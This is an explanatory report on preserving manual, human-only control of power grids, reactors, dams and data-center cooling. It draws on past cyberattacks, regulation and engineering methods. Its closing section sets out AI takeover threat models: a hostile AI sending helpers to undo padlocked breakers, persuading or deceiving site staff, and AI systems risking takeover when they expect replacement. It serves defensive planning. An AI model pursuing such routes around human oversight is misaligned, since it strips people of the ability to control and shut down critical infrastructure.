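In a traditional substation, a copper wire connects the protective relay to the breaker's trip coil. Before testing the relay, a technician opens a test switch in that wire. The gap is visible, and no program can send a trip signal across it.

In a digital substation, the relay sends a message over optical fiber to an electronic box beside the breaker, which energizes the coil. IEC 61850, the international standard for these systems, allows about 3 milliseconds for the fastest trip messages. To isolate a relay for testing, a technician usually marks its messages as tests so the box's software ignores them. An intruder who could reprogram the relay or the box could defeat this isolation.

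A technician can still unplug the fiber, but that may interrupt messages for several breakers. The short copper connection between the box and the trip coil is a better place to intervene. If designers put a test switch there, a crew that distrusts the digital equipment can stop it from tripping the breaker, though the line would then need other protection against short circuits. The breaker's mechanical trip button still works.

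Utilities have good reasons to use fiber. A few fiber cables can replace many kilometers of copper. Fiber also makes the control building safer, because the transformers that measure current can produce lethal voltages if someone disconnects their wiring under load. The relay repeats its messages even when nothing is wrong, so the receiving equipment detects a broken fiber within seconds, while a broken trip wire without a monitor might go unnoticed until a fault.

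### Breakers that a program switches

A small traditional breaker trips when an overload heats and bends a metal strip, or when the current from a short circuit activates an electromagnet. A solid-state breaker replaces the main moving contacts with semiconductors, and electronics control when these switch off.

The benefit is speed. The energy that an electric arc releases is roughly

energy = arc power × time

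so a breaker that interrupts the current in 50 microseconds instead of 50 milliseconds cuts the energy by a factor of 1,000. This could prevent severe burns. Solid-state breakers are still expensive and waste some power as heat, which has limited their use.

Semiconductor switches leak a little current when they are off, and they often fail in the conducting state. Designers therefore add mechanical contacts in series to isolate the circuit. People on site can cut the power and keep it off if these contacts can be opened with a handle and padlocked, but if only a motor can move them, they have to find another switch upstream.

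Networked breakers with ordinary contacts are a less drastic change. A small motor opens and closes the breaker on command, but the metal strip and magnet may still trip it without software. Buyers need to check whether the motor can override the handle.

### Software inside equipment bought as analog

Owners can also remove a human-only control point without knowing it. A manufacturer may redesign a timer or valve actuator around a microprocessor and sell it as a replacement for the old model. NRC's *Embedded Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems* (2016) warned that safety equipment might contain such parts even if the purchase documents did not identify them.

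The notice defines an embedded digital device as a component that needs software, firmware or programmable logic and is built into equipment to perform a safety function. Breakers, time-delay relays, pumps, diesel generators and uninterruptible power supplies can all contain one.

The NRC's definition includes FPGAs, and the notice rejects the view that such devices are strictly hardware. Constellation nevertheless said the configured chip in Limerick's modules is "considered a hardware device (i.e., not software)". The distinction matters for safety because every copy of a chip can contain the same logic error, even if the chip runs no program in the ordinary sense.

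In two incidents in the notice, digital parts introduced new ways to fail. In one, at Beaver Valley Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, the owner replaced electromechanical timers with microprocessor-based ones in the equipment that connects emergency loads to the diesel generators. The new timers had a common-cause failure because the checks before installation had not adequately represented conditions in the plant.

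At Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama, both pumps that circulate water through the reactor core stopped on 19 August 2006, and operators shut the reactor down by hand. Excessive network traffic had disrupted the pumps' electronic drives, which could not have happened with the technology in use when the reactor started up in 1977. The traffic probably came from a faulty controller in a water treatment system on the same network. Nobody had attacked the plant, but the incident shows that a fault in a minor system can reach important equipment through a shared network.

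The notice urged owners to look for embedded devices early but required no action or reply, so it did not create a national inventory. An owner who wants to be certain about a part can ask the manufacturer for a written declaration or have an engineer open a sample.

### Plants and substations without staff

Remote operation removes people from the site even where the old equipment stays. This saves grid companies money, since staffing 200 substations would take 1,000 operators and, at $100,000 each, cost $100 million a year. It also keeps workers away from breakers if one explodes.

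Hydroelectric companies can run many dams from one control center. The generators may still have local controls, but someone has to notice a problem and travel to the dam to use them. In April 2025, intruders remotely opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, and water flowed out for about four hours before anyone stopped it. The dam was not in danger, but the same delay could have been serious at another site.

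Many wind and solar farms depend on remote access by their suppliers. A turbine manufacturer may monitor hundreds of turbines, change their settings and restart them after a fault. This is cheaper than sending a technician, and the manufacturer often knows the equipment better than the owner does.

Remote access can give one supplier control over many otherwise separate wind farms. A supplier with control over 60 farms of 50 MW each could switch off 3,000 MW at once, about the largest sudden loss that continental Europe's fastest reserves are designed to cover. A local service switch can usually block remote starts while a technician works on a turbine, but it can't help the owner keep the turbine running if the supplier's software stops it.

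### The December 2025 attack in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes the aim as purely destructive.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged equipment in the typically unstaffed substations that connect the farms to the grid. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the large heat plant, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data.

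CERT Polska judged that the attackers' access had put generation at risk, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. In two cases the attackers also disabled digital protective relays by deleting their files, which would not be possible with electromechanical relays because they have no files.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed that attackers had also hit a second, smaller heat plant that day. This time they did stop machinery, shutting down a steam turbine and the plant's process water treatment system. The plant supplies heat to about 50,000 residents, but none of them lost heat or electricity.

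The attackers had reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with remote sites. Although the network was private, its settings allowed devices at unrelated facilities to connect to one another. CERT Polska found that such settings were common in Poland.

The plant's operators started resetting the affected controllers and reloading their programs from backups at about 7:30 a.m., half an hour after the attack began, although the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10. The staff at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance, and they recovered before they knew about the attack. This shows the value of having staff on site who know the equipment and have backups at hand.

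In February 2022, an attack on a satellite network cut remote monitoring of about 5,800 Enercon wind turbines in central Europe. Like the wind farms, those turbines kept running on their local controllers. The two cases are good evidence that wind farms can operate for a while without a remote link, but they provide little evidence of how farms would fare against an intruder who used the link to stop the turbines.

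People may lose some control over a farm even while it keeps generating. While the link was down, the Polish grid companies could not have remotely ordered a farm to reduce its output. They would have had to call the owner, send someone to open a breaker, or use another substation to disconnect the farm.

### Reactors without an operator on site

Companies that want to build microreactors hope to run them with very few people. Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules* describes a microreactor as a design that generates 20 MW of electricity or less. No commercial microreactor is operating anywhere yet.

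The cost of staff explains the interest in remote operation. Suppose two operators must be on duty at all times, which takes ten people, and each costs $150,000 a year. For a 5 MW reactor running 90% of the time, the cost per megawatt-hour is

$1,500,000 ÷ (5 × 8,760 × 0.9) ≈ $38

For a 1,100 MW reactor, the same crew would cost about 17 cents per megawatt-hour.

US nuclear rules are changing to allow reactors to run with fewer staff. Part 53, a new optional licensing framework for advanced reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* describes the framework as written with smaller crews and remote operation in mind.

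A second framework, Part 57, is aimed at microreactors and other low-consequence designs. The NRC published the proposed rule on 1 May and asked for comments by 15 June, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The NRC says in its summary that applicants could include features and programs for off-site or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a fleet of reactors.

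These provisions could still change before a final rule. The NRC specifically asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. The May 2025 presidential order that started the overhaul of the agency's regulations called for final rules within 18 months, by late November 2026.

Supporters have a reasonable safety argument. A small reactor contains much less radioactive material than a large one, and many designs shed leftover heat without pumps and slow their own chain reaction as they heat up. Software cannot switch off these physical effects. They protect against an accident, but an intruder could still shut down a reactor that a remote town relied on for electricity.

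Owners could keep a human-only control point without a permanent crew by installing a hardwired shutdown button and a key-operated switch that blocks restarts, but someone would have to live close enough to use them. If one operator watched twenty reactors from another state, a fault in the shared control center could affect all twenty at once.

### AI in charge of cooling

AI systems already control physical equipment in data centers. Google began using AI recommendations to adjust its cooling in 2016, and in 2018 it described a system that applied them directly. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of different settings and sent the settings it selected to the data center. The local control system checked each instruction against safety limits before carrying it out. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

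Operators could return to ordinary automatic control at any time. That is a sensible safeguard against a bad recommendation, but the safety limits and the ordinary controls are both software, so an intruder who controlled the local system could change them.

Cooling is as essential to the servers as electricity. Consider a 5 MW computer hall containing 10,000 cubic meters of air. Heating that air by one degree Celsius takes about 12 megajoules, so the servers could do it in

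12 MJ ÷ 5 MW = 2.4 seconds

The building and equipment absorb heat too, so the real rise would be slower. Even so, without cooling, many servers would slow down or shut off within minutes. A person who closed a hand-operated cooling valve could therefore stop the hall's servers even if the electricity stayed on. The sudden heat might damage equipment, so this is a poor substitute for opening the rack breakers.

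People may also want to keep the cooling running when a program would stop it. Traditional pump panels have a switch marked HAND, OFF and AUTO. If the switch is wired directly to the motor's contactor, turning it to HAND runs the pump without the controller, provided the other conditions for running are met. This is one of the few simple devices that let people run equipment as well as stop it. When owners replace the contactor with an electronic drive, HAND often becomes a button on the drive's keypad, and the drive's software determines what the button does. A bypass contactor with its own switch would preserve the old function.

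### How fast the old equipment is disappearing

No public count shows how many human-only control points remain. The evidence is clearest for reactors. The NRC stated in January that "much of today's operating fleet still relies on analog controls", but gave no number. Some plants made smaller changes before Limerick. Oconee in South Carolina, for example, began installing digital reactor protection in 2011. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had it from the start.

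The remaining conversions will probably take decades. The US has roughly 95 operating reactors, and owners normally make changes this large during refueling outages, which are 18 to 24 months apart. If 80 reactors still needed a conversion and owners completed four a year, the work would take 20 years. Limerick's review took 39 months, but its approval could speed up the remaining conversions by giving other owners a design to copy. Some owners may decide that an old reactor won't run long enough to repay the cost of converting it.

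Protective relays are harder to count because no regulator publishes a national total by type. US utilities must report the type of relay involved when one operates incorrectly, but these reports don't show the mix in service. A utility that replaced 4% of its original electromechanical relays each year would need 25 years to finish, and by then many of the first digital relays would also be due for replacement.

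There is no national count of substations that people can still operate entirely by hand. Remote control is probably close to universal on the high-voltage grid and less common on small local lines. Substations that rely on fiber for their trip signals are still a minority in the US, but utilities can choose that design for any new substation.

Replacement rates also understate how quickly barriers disappear, because a utility can fit a motor to a hand-cranked disconnect in a day or two without replacing the switch. Restoring a barrier can take much longer if the owner has removed the old wiring and the technicians who understood it have retired.

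## Keeping manual operation possible: laws, methods and experience

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers entered the control systems of three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and opened breakers at about 30 substations. Some 225,000 customers lost power, in the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack. The companies still had hand-operated equipment and technicians who understood it, so crews were able to drive to the substations and restore most of the supply by hand within about six hours.

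### How Ukrainian crews restored the power

The attackers had been in the companies' networks for more than six months, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by the security training institute SANS and E-ISAC, the US electricity industry's center for sharing threat information. They stole passwords, learned to use the operators' SCADA software, and opened the breakers through it on the day of the attack. Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* recalls that operators watched their own cursors move across the screen while they tried to regain control.

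The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They erased workstations, cut the backup power to some of the companies' computers and flooded a call center with thousands of calls. At the substations, they corrupted the firmware of the small devices that passed network commands to the equipment, so operators could not have closed the breakers from the control room even with new computers.

None of this damaged the breakers' own mechanisms, so workers could still close them on site. Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* attributes the blackout's short duration to the grid's "relatively shallow level of digital automation", which let engineers bypass the compromised controls with manual switches.

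Automation had made the attack possible. SANS and E-ISAC consider the three companies attractive targets because intruders could open their breakers remotely at many substations. Crews were able to restore power because they could still operate the grid manually.

The companies restored power much faster than they restored their control systems. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, based on interviews with the companies' staff, reports that all three companies were still running under constrained operations when the US team published its findings two months later.

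The blackout was also small, and SANS and E-ISAC rate its effect on Ukraine's power system as a whole as low. Crews restored thirty substations in six hours. A country that lost 3,000 at once would need a hundred times as many crews to recover as fast.

Attackers can also target manual switching. A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour before crews restored power by hand. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, later argued that the attackers had also tried to disable digital protective relays, so that crews who hurriedly closed the breakers would reconnect equipment without protection. That part of the attack failed. A crew restoring power after such an attack needs a way to check the relays before closing the breakers.

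### The "retro" bill

In January 2017, US Senators Angus King and Jim Risch introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, mainly because of the Ukrainian blackout. *King legislation protecting energy grid from cyberattacks included in finalized 2020 defense*, from King's office, describes the aim as examining whether "low-tech redundancies", such as manual procedures, could replace automated systems. An attacker would then have to physically touch the equipment.

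The idea had come from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research center. Michael Assante had led its Aurora test, in which remote signals to a relay destroyed a generator by throwing it out of step with the grid. In 2015, two months before Ukraine lost power, he and two coauthors called for utilities to isolate their most critical equipment from increasingly complex control networks.

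Fairley describes four ways of doing this. A utility can strengthen its manual backups, keep some equipment under manual control all the time, or decline some digital controls from the start. The fourth is a small circuit that Tim Roxey, one of Assante's coauthors, was developing to protect large rotating machines such as a city's water pumps. It measures the grid's alternating current and blocks any switching command that would connect the machine out of step with the grid. The circuit has no network connection and nobody can reprogram it, so a person has to go to the device to alter it.

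The bill had critics and gaps. The Washington Examiner's *Senators want to go low-tech to improve electrical grid security* (2017) quotes Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, defending the industry's existing security standards as rigorous, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The article also notes that manual controls would not protect against physical attacks, such as the 2013 sniper attack that disabled 17 transformers at a California substation.

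Both chambers passed versions of the bill in summer 2019, and it became law on 20 December as Section 5726 of the annual defense act. The text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required a two-year pilot program at the national laboratories to evaluate ways of isolating critical control systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems" and physical controls. Congress authorized $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. Participation was voluntary, and the section specified that it gave no agency power to issue new regulations, so utilities could decline to take part and continue removing their handwheels.

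The working group became a task force, and 35 organizations contributed to its work. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022), the task force produced 20 new categories of weaknesses in industrial control systems, a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, and model network designs for the energy sector. It also wrote a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", the use of design decisions to block cyberattacks or limit their damage. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* explains that the weaknesses include human and operational ones as well as software faults.

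Engineers can use all of this, but it doesn't show how well analog and manual controls would work in a modern utility, the question that made the bill unusual. The law required a final report to Congress on the feasibility of each method the pilot studied. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* page lists that report as "coming soon", although it describes the two-year effort in the past tense. Some results may exist but be confidential, because the law exempts from public disclosure the information that companies share under the program.

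### Designing out the worst outcome

INL's method for deciding which equipment deserves such treatment is consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE). *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells teams to assume that the adversary is already inside, with every password, a good understanding of the plant and all the necessary tools. The team can then concentrate on what an attack could do, without having to guess how likely one is.

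For example, if a water company supplies a city through one pumping station with three large pumps, the function to protect is moving water from the treatment works to the city.

In phase 1, consequence prioritization, the company first decides what it could not tolerate, such as leaving half the city without water for more than a week. The team lists physical events that could cause this, discards those that no cyberattack could bring about, and scores the rest. Freeman and colleagues suggest criteria and a scale of 0, 1, 3 and 5 for none, low, medium and high. The scores below are invented and added without weighting, although a team could give some criteria more weight.

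| Criterion | Altered programs stop the pumps | Bad switching destroys the pumps' motors |
|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 5 | 5 |
| Duration | 1 | 5 |
| Number of devices to restore | 3 | 3 |
| Direct danger to people | 0 | 3 |
| Doubt about whether the system can be trusted again | 3 | 3 |
| Cost | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 24 |

The company can reload a program within a day, but a large motor may take months to replace, so the design aims to keep the motors from being destroyed.

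In phase 2, system-of-systems analysis, the team traces everything this event depends on. It might find that a digital relay controls the switching, that a contractor maintains the relay from a laptop, and that nobody checks the laptop. INL calls such a dependency "unverified trust".

In Phase 3, consequence-based targeting, the team works out what an attacker would need to know and access to carry out the attack, such as the station's electrical drawings, the relay's settings and the contractor's laptop.

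In phase 4, mitigations and protections, the first choice is an engineering change that makes the physical damage impossible. A circuit like Roxey's would qualify because it would block the damaging command no matter who sent it. If no such change is practical, the company uses the list from phase 3 to watch for an attacker collecting what the attack requires.

The circuit would protect the motors, but an intruder could still stop the pumps, which is the event with the lower score. To keep the pumps running in that case, the company would need manual switches that bypass the controllers and staff who could run the station with them. A team that sets its threshold at a week might never address this problem, even though two days without water would disrupt a city.

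CCE also takes a lot of engineers' time, and outsiders can't easily judge its results because participating companies have good reasons to keep their worst scenarios secret. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Case Study* (2020) works through a substation outage in an invented country, Baltavia. The example can teach the method, but it can't show how many real weaknesses the method finds or how many owners pay to fix them.

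### Solar farms, warships and a law in Montana

Lithuania has gone further than the US in one respect, by making a limit on remote access compulsory. In November 2024 its parliament barred suppliers from countries it considers a threat to national security, including China, from remotely accessing the control systems of solar, wind and storage plants larger than 100 kilowatts. The rule took effect for new plants in May 2025, and existing plants had another year to comply.

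Owners may still buy Chinese equipment, but a Chinese supplier may not control it remotely. This addresses the danger of a foreign supplier switching off many plants at once. It does not reserve control for humans, since the owner or a Lithuanian service company can still operate the plant over a network. The rule also exempts systems below its threshold, so it would not cover ten thousand household systems of 10 kilowatts each, which together add up to 100 megawatts.

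The US Navy went back to physical controls for a different reason. In August 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had been trying to split steering and speed control between two touchscreen consoles. They transferred steering to the wrong console and unintentionally slowed only one propeller, which turned the ship into the tanker's path. US accident investigators criticized both the touchscreen system's design and the crew's training. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers, after sailors said in surveys that they strongly preferred them.

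With two levers side by side, a sailor can see and feel that one propeller is set slower than the other. Levers make a machine's state obvious, which is useful in any emergency. But a lever that only sends its position to a computer has the same weakness as the first of the pump's three stop buttons. The Navy solved a problem of human error, but it would need to examine the wiring to learn whether the levers also protect against an intruder.

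In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia and several other countries published joint, non-binding guidance on using AI in operational technology. They want people to remain responsible for decisions that affect safety, and they want AI systems to fail in a way that lets a plant return to its ordinary controls. The agencies strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions, and warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

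As introduced, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 would have required anyone who put an AI system in control of critical infrastructure to ensure that they could disable it and revert to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators amended this requirement before passing the act, which mainly protects the private use of computers from state restrictions. The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) instead requires the company to "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognized framework.

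An inspector could have tested the original duty by asking the staff to switch the AI off and run the plant, but a company can meet the present one with a document written after the AI is already in control. The NIST framework, one of those Montana accepts, recommends a way to deactivate AI systems, but a company only has to consider it. The section sets no deadline, and a plan written under federal requirements counts as compliance. The section also cites a standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for 42001, the international standard on managing AI.

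The original wording was also vague, because "a reasonable amount of time" could mean minutes at a chemical plant or days at a reservoir. Legislators could have fixed this by asking each owner to set a time and show they could meet it.

### Norsk Hydro on paper

On 19 March 2019, ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The company disconnected its sites from one another, refused to pay and, without preparation, switched to manual procedures where it could.

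The effect varied widely. Hydro's power plants ran normally, and its smelters kept producing metal with more manual work than usual. A few days later, the division that presses aluminum into shapes for customers was running at about half its normal output. After a week, most of that division had recovered to 70–80%, but the unit that makes parts for buildings was still almost stopped. Hydro estimated the cost for the first half of the year at 550 to 650 million kroner, roughly $70 million.

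A smelter makes much the same product every day, but staff at a pressing plant need to know which customer ordered which shape in which alloy. That information was on the encrypted computers, so they worked from whatever printed orders they could find. Office workers helped on production lines, and at some plants retired employees came back because they remembered how to run the plants without the computers.

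Hydro's staff improvised well after losing their orders and records, which is encouraging, but much of the machinery still had working controllers. If the attackers had also altered the controllers' programs, as in Ukraine's substations, output would probably have fallen much further. Hydro was also lucky that it could call back pensioners who knew how to work manually. That isn't possible for a plant whose last manual operators retired twenty years ago.

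### A valve nobody could reach at Fukushima

Staff at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan took most of a day to use the equipment's manual mode, even though they were on site. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 had flooded the plant's electrical equipment, and reactor 1 lost its cooling. Steam built up in the containment, the steel vessel around the reactor. To keep the containment from failing, operators had to vent it to the outside air through valves that normally needed electricity or compressed air.

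Shortly after midnight, the plant's manager told the staff to prepare for venting. They had no procedure for doing it without power, so they studied drawings by flashlight to find out which valves had handles. The government and the company approved the venting at about 1:30 a.m., but the staff waited until they heard that nearby residents had left.

The first two workers set out just after 9 a.m. and opened one valve partway by hand in about ten minutes. A second pair went to the other valve, deeper in the building, but turned back because the radiation would probably have put them over the emergency dose limit of 100 millisieverts before they finished. Other workers found a portable compressor and connected it to the valve's air line. The pressure fell at about 2:30 p.m., more than 14 hours after the order to prepare.

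Turning the first handle was the shortest part of the job. The rest of the time was spent finding a method, getting decisions and trying to reach a place that the accident had made dangerous. By then the fuel had melted, and about an hour later hydrogen exploded in the upper part of the building.

In response, the NRC ordered US plants with similar containments in 2013 to install vents that operators could still operate during a severe accident, with controls in places they could safely reach. Designers can apply the same idea to other hazards, for example by running a long rod from a valve through a wall to a handle on the far side.

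### The time test

The NRC already had a test for whether a manual action is realistic. Its 2007 guidance on actions during fires requires a plant's owner to show that

time available > time to notice + time to decide + time to travel + time to act

with enough margin for things that go wrong. The owner must also consider heat, smoke, radiation and lighting along the route, whether the staff have working instruments, radios and tools, and whether enough people are on duty. A crew then has to demonstrate the action at the plant.

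The same test applies to an unstaffed substation. Suppose an intruder has opened the breakers that supply a city's pumping station. The city's tanks hold 9,000 cubic meters of water and its residents use 3,000 an hour, so a crew has three hours to get the pumps running again. All the times below are illustrative.

| Minutes | Ordinary weekday | Winter night, false readings on the screens |
|---|---|---|
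| Notice the outage | 10 | 40 |
| Decide to send a crew | 15 | 30 |
| Travel | 50 | 80 |
| Inspect and switch by hand | 30 | 45 |
| Time required | 105 | 195 |
| Time available | 180 | 180 |
| Margin | 75 | −15 |

The plan leaves ample time on a weekday but too little on the winter night, when an attack would be more likely. Either of two cheap changes could make up the shortfall. A pressure gauge in the water main, with an alarm line separate from SCADA, might cut the time to notice from 40 minutes to 10, turning the shortfall into a 15-minute margin. Posting a crew at the substation whenever officials warn of an attack would remove the 80 minutes of travel and leave a 65-minute margin.

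One crew can't cover many sites. If a second substation is 40 minutes' drive from the first and needs another 30 minutes of work, the crew finishes there after 175 minutes on a weekday, with five minutes to spare. It would be over an hour late at a third. An owner who tests each substation separately could report that they all pass, even though an attack on all of them at once would leave most of the city without water.

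Some hazards, such as an overspeeding turbine, develop too fast for any crew to respond. Manual operation suits slower problems, where tanks, batteries or fuel give people hours to act. Owners can add some of that time by building bigger tanks.

The NRC wrote its test for fires, so it doesn't account for an attacker who deliberately feeds operators false information. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised owners to plan on the assumption that their control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Under that assumption, the first two rows of the table become the hardest to estimate, because a deceived operator may not notice that anything is wrong.

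### Do people keep the skill?

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people only the rare emergencies, so they get little practice for the hardest cases.

To test how well airline pilots retain their manual flying skills, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. Most could still fly accurately by the instruments, though many said they rarely practiced it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew did worse at these tasks.

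If the same holds for power and water, an operator who hasn't closed a breaker by hand for ten years may still be able to close one but struggle to decide which to close first. This is a guess from a small study of a different job, but it fits Fukushima, where working out what to do took longer than turning the handle.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% in the months afterwards. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

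Few comparable measurements exist for grid and plant operators. Pilots, at least, must regularly show their skills in a simulator. US grid rules require transmission companies to train field staff for unusual switching tasks in a blackout, but the minimum is two hours every two calendar years.

### Proving the fallback before the AI takes over

AI already runs some industrial equipment directly. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, with the ordinary safety systems still in place. Some people concerned with AI safety have proposed requiring owners to prove that their staff can run a system without AI before the AI takes control, and to keep proving it afterwards.

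One version sets the target at 72 hours, much less than the three months of isolation that Australia's CI Fortify guidance aims for. The owner would define in advance which conditions force the AI off, such as failed sensors or advice that contradicts what operators can see. The operator on duty could switch it off without asking a manager. In drills, the owner would measure how long the crew took to bring the plant to a stable state and compare this with a limit of, say, 30 minutes. After a real failure, the AI would return first as an adviser while people kept control.

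This is the duty that Montana dropped, with a number and a test added. It would usefully expose any fallback that exists only in a manual. So far its supporters have relied mostly on comparisons with aviation and medicine and on hypothetical exercises, so nobody knows how many plants would fail the test.

The cost of a drill depends on what it switches off. If an AI system raises a plant's output by 2% and the staff run the plant without it for one day in thirty, the plant loses about 0.07% of its output, a small loss for keeping a crew in practice. A drill that switches off the controllers is much more expensive and can be dangerous, because someone may make a mistake with live equipment. Owners could run drills on one pump or feeder at a time and use a simulator for the rest, though a simulator won't reveal that a handwheel has rusted in place.

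A handful of successful drills would also be only limited evidence. If ten out of ten crews pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The evidence is even weaker if the owner picks the crews and announces the date. An inspector who arrived unannounced and tested whoever was on shift would learn more from fewer drills.

Most manual-operation drills would have the crew practice working without the AI system, with accurate instruments and a quiet control room. A crew trained only for that might not know what to do if the system were still running and sending them false readings. To follow CISA's advice, the inspector would have to falsify some of the readings on the screens and see whether the crew went to check the gauges.

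## Whether keeping these control points would prolong human custody

An attacker can copy a program that works against one substation to a thousand similar ones with little extra effort, but physical work has to be repeated at each site. Suppose people have padlocked the breakers open at those thousand substations, and an AI system sends twenty helpers to close them again. If each helper visited four sites a day, the job would take 12.5 days. If each visit carried a 1% chance of detection, the chance of finishing all thousand unnoticed would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

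Human-only control points could slow a takeover, make it easier to notice and leave people something to withhold. These advantages shrink if the AI system needs only a few sites. A handful of helpers might be enough to take over one data center and the plant that powers it.

### The case for taking equipment out of digital reach

Idaho National Laboratory, where consequence-driven engineering began, now cites AI as a reason to redesign infrastructure. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson argues that defenders have kept up with attackers for thirty years only because each new gap was small enough to close. He thinks AI may open gaps too quickly for defenders to close, and points to the thousands of serious vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found in operating systems and browsers.

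Steffenson, who manages research on sabotage at the laboratory, wants owners to identify the functions that must not fail and engineer their worst failures "out of digital reach". Most systems would stay connected. He expects such redesigns to make more financial sense as monitoring and incident response become more expensive, because owners pay for a redesign only once, but he gives no figures.

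His argument concerns sabotage, and limiting the damage from sabotage is not the same as keeping custody.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases in which people could regain control of an escaped AI system at extreme cost from those in which they never could. To keep more cases recoverable, he suggests that all large-scale power generation and distribution retain a physical rapid shutdown that people control and no cyberattack can bypass. Restarting would require two people to authenticate physically. He offers this as an example for experts to refine.

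He also expects such measures to deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because it would be less sure of succeeding. But he notes that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon may take large risks, and deterrence would work poorly on a system with little to lose.

*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, by RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater, defends the general principle. It points out that even a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, would be subject to the limits of physics and computation. In its example, two people protect a message from an AI eavesdropper by moving their encryption keys offline, shielding their equipment from radio signals, and finally encrypting with truly random keys that they use only once. The paper argues that each defense slows the attacker and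 raises the chance of detection, as does any need to persuade several people at once, though it does not call these defenses unbeatable.

A message between two people is much easier to isolate than a power grid, so the example supports the principle better than it supports any particular plant design. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that human attackers have already beaten several of these safeguards, including air gaps with Stuxnet. It also argues that probably no one could protect everything an AI system might turn against people, from water supplies to self-driving cars, before a fast-improving system arrived.

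The reply nevertheless supports giving fewer people access to vital infrastructure and lengthening the chain of people an AI system would have to convince. According to the reply, one large advantage of hardening is that it works against anybody's AI, whereas a company that trains its own model to behave well does nothing about a hostile state's model.

Stuxnet shows that air gaps can fail, but a barrier that sometimes fails can still delay an attacker. The deeper disagreement is about how much more often barriers would fail against a far more capable attacker. *Option control*, an essay on preventing AI takeover, examines the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. If that is right, physical barriers would achieve little by themselves. Nobody can test this by experiment, and the *International AI Safety Report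 2026* calls current efforts to make society resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested".

### A model with four routes

How much time a barrier buys depends on the ways around it. Suppose a hostile AI system exists, and human custody of a facility ends as soon as one of four routes succeeds:

- **Network access:** the system commands or reprograms the equipment remotely.
- **People:** it persuades, deceives or pays someone at the site.
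- **Machines:** it uses robots to do the physical work.
- **Voluntary handover:** the owners give it control, perhaps because it runs the plant more cheaply.

*Preventing AI's from Taking Over the World* also lists four paths to a takeover but divides them differently, beginning with people willingly handing over power.

If each route succeeds at a constant yearly rate, independently of the others, then

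mean custody in years = 1 ÷ (network + people + machines + handover)

A rate of 0.5 means that a route would take two years on average if it were the only one. All the rates in the table are invented for illustration.

| Assumption | Network | People | Machines | Handover | Mean custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 year |
| Barriers cut the network rate by nine-tenths | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 years |
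| The same barriers, but the AI system turns its efforts to people | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 years |
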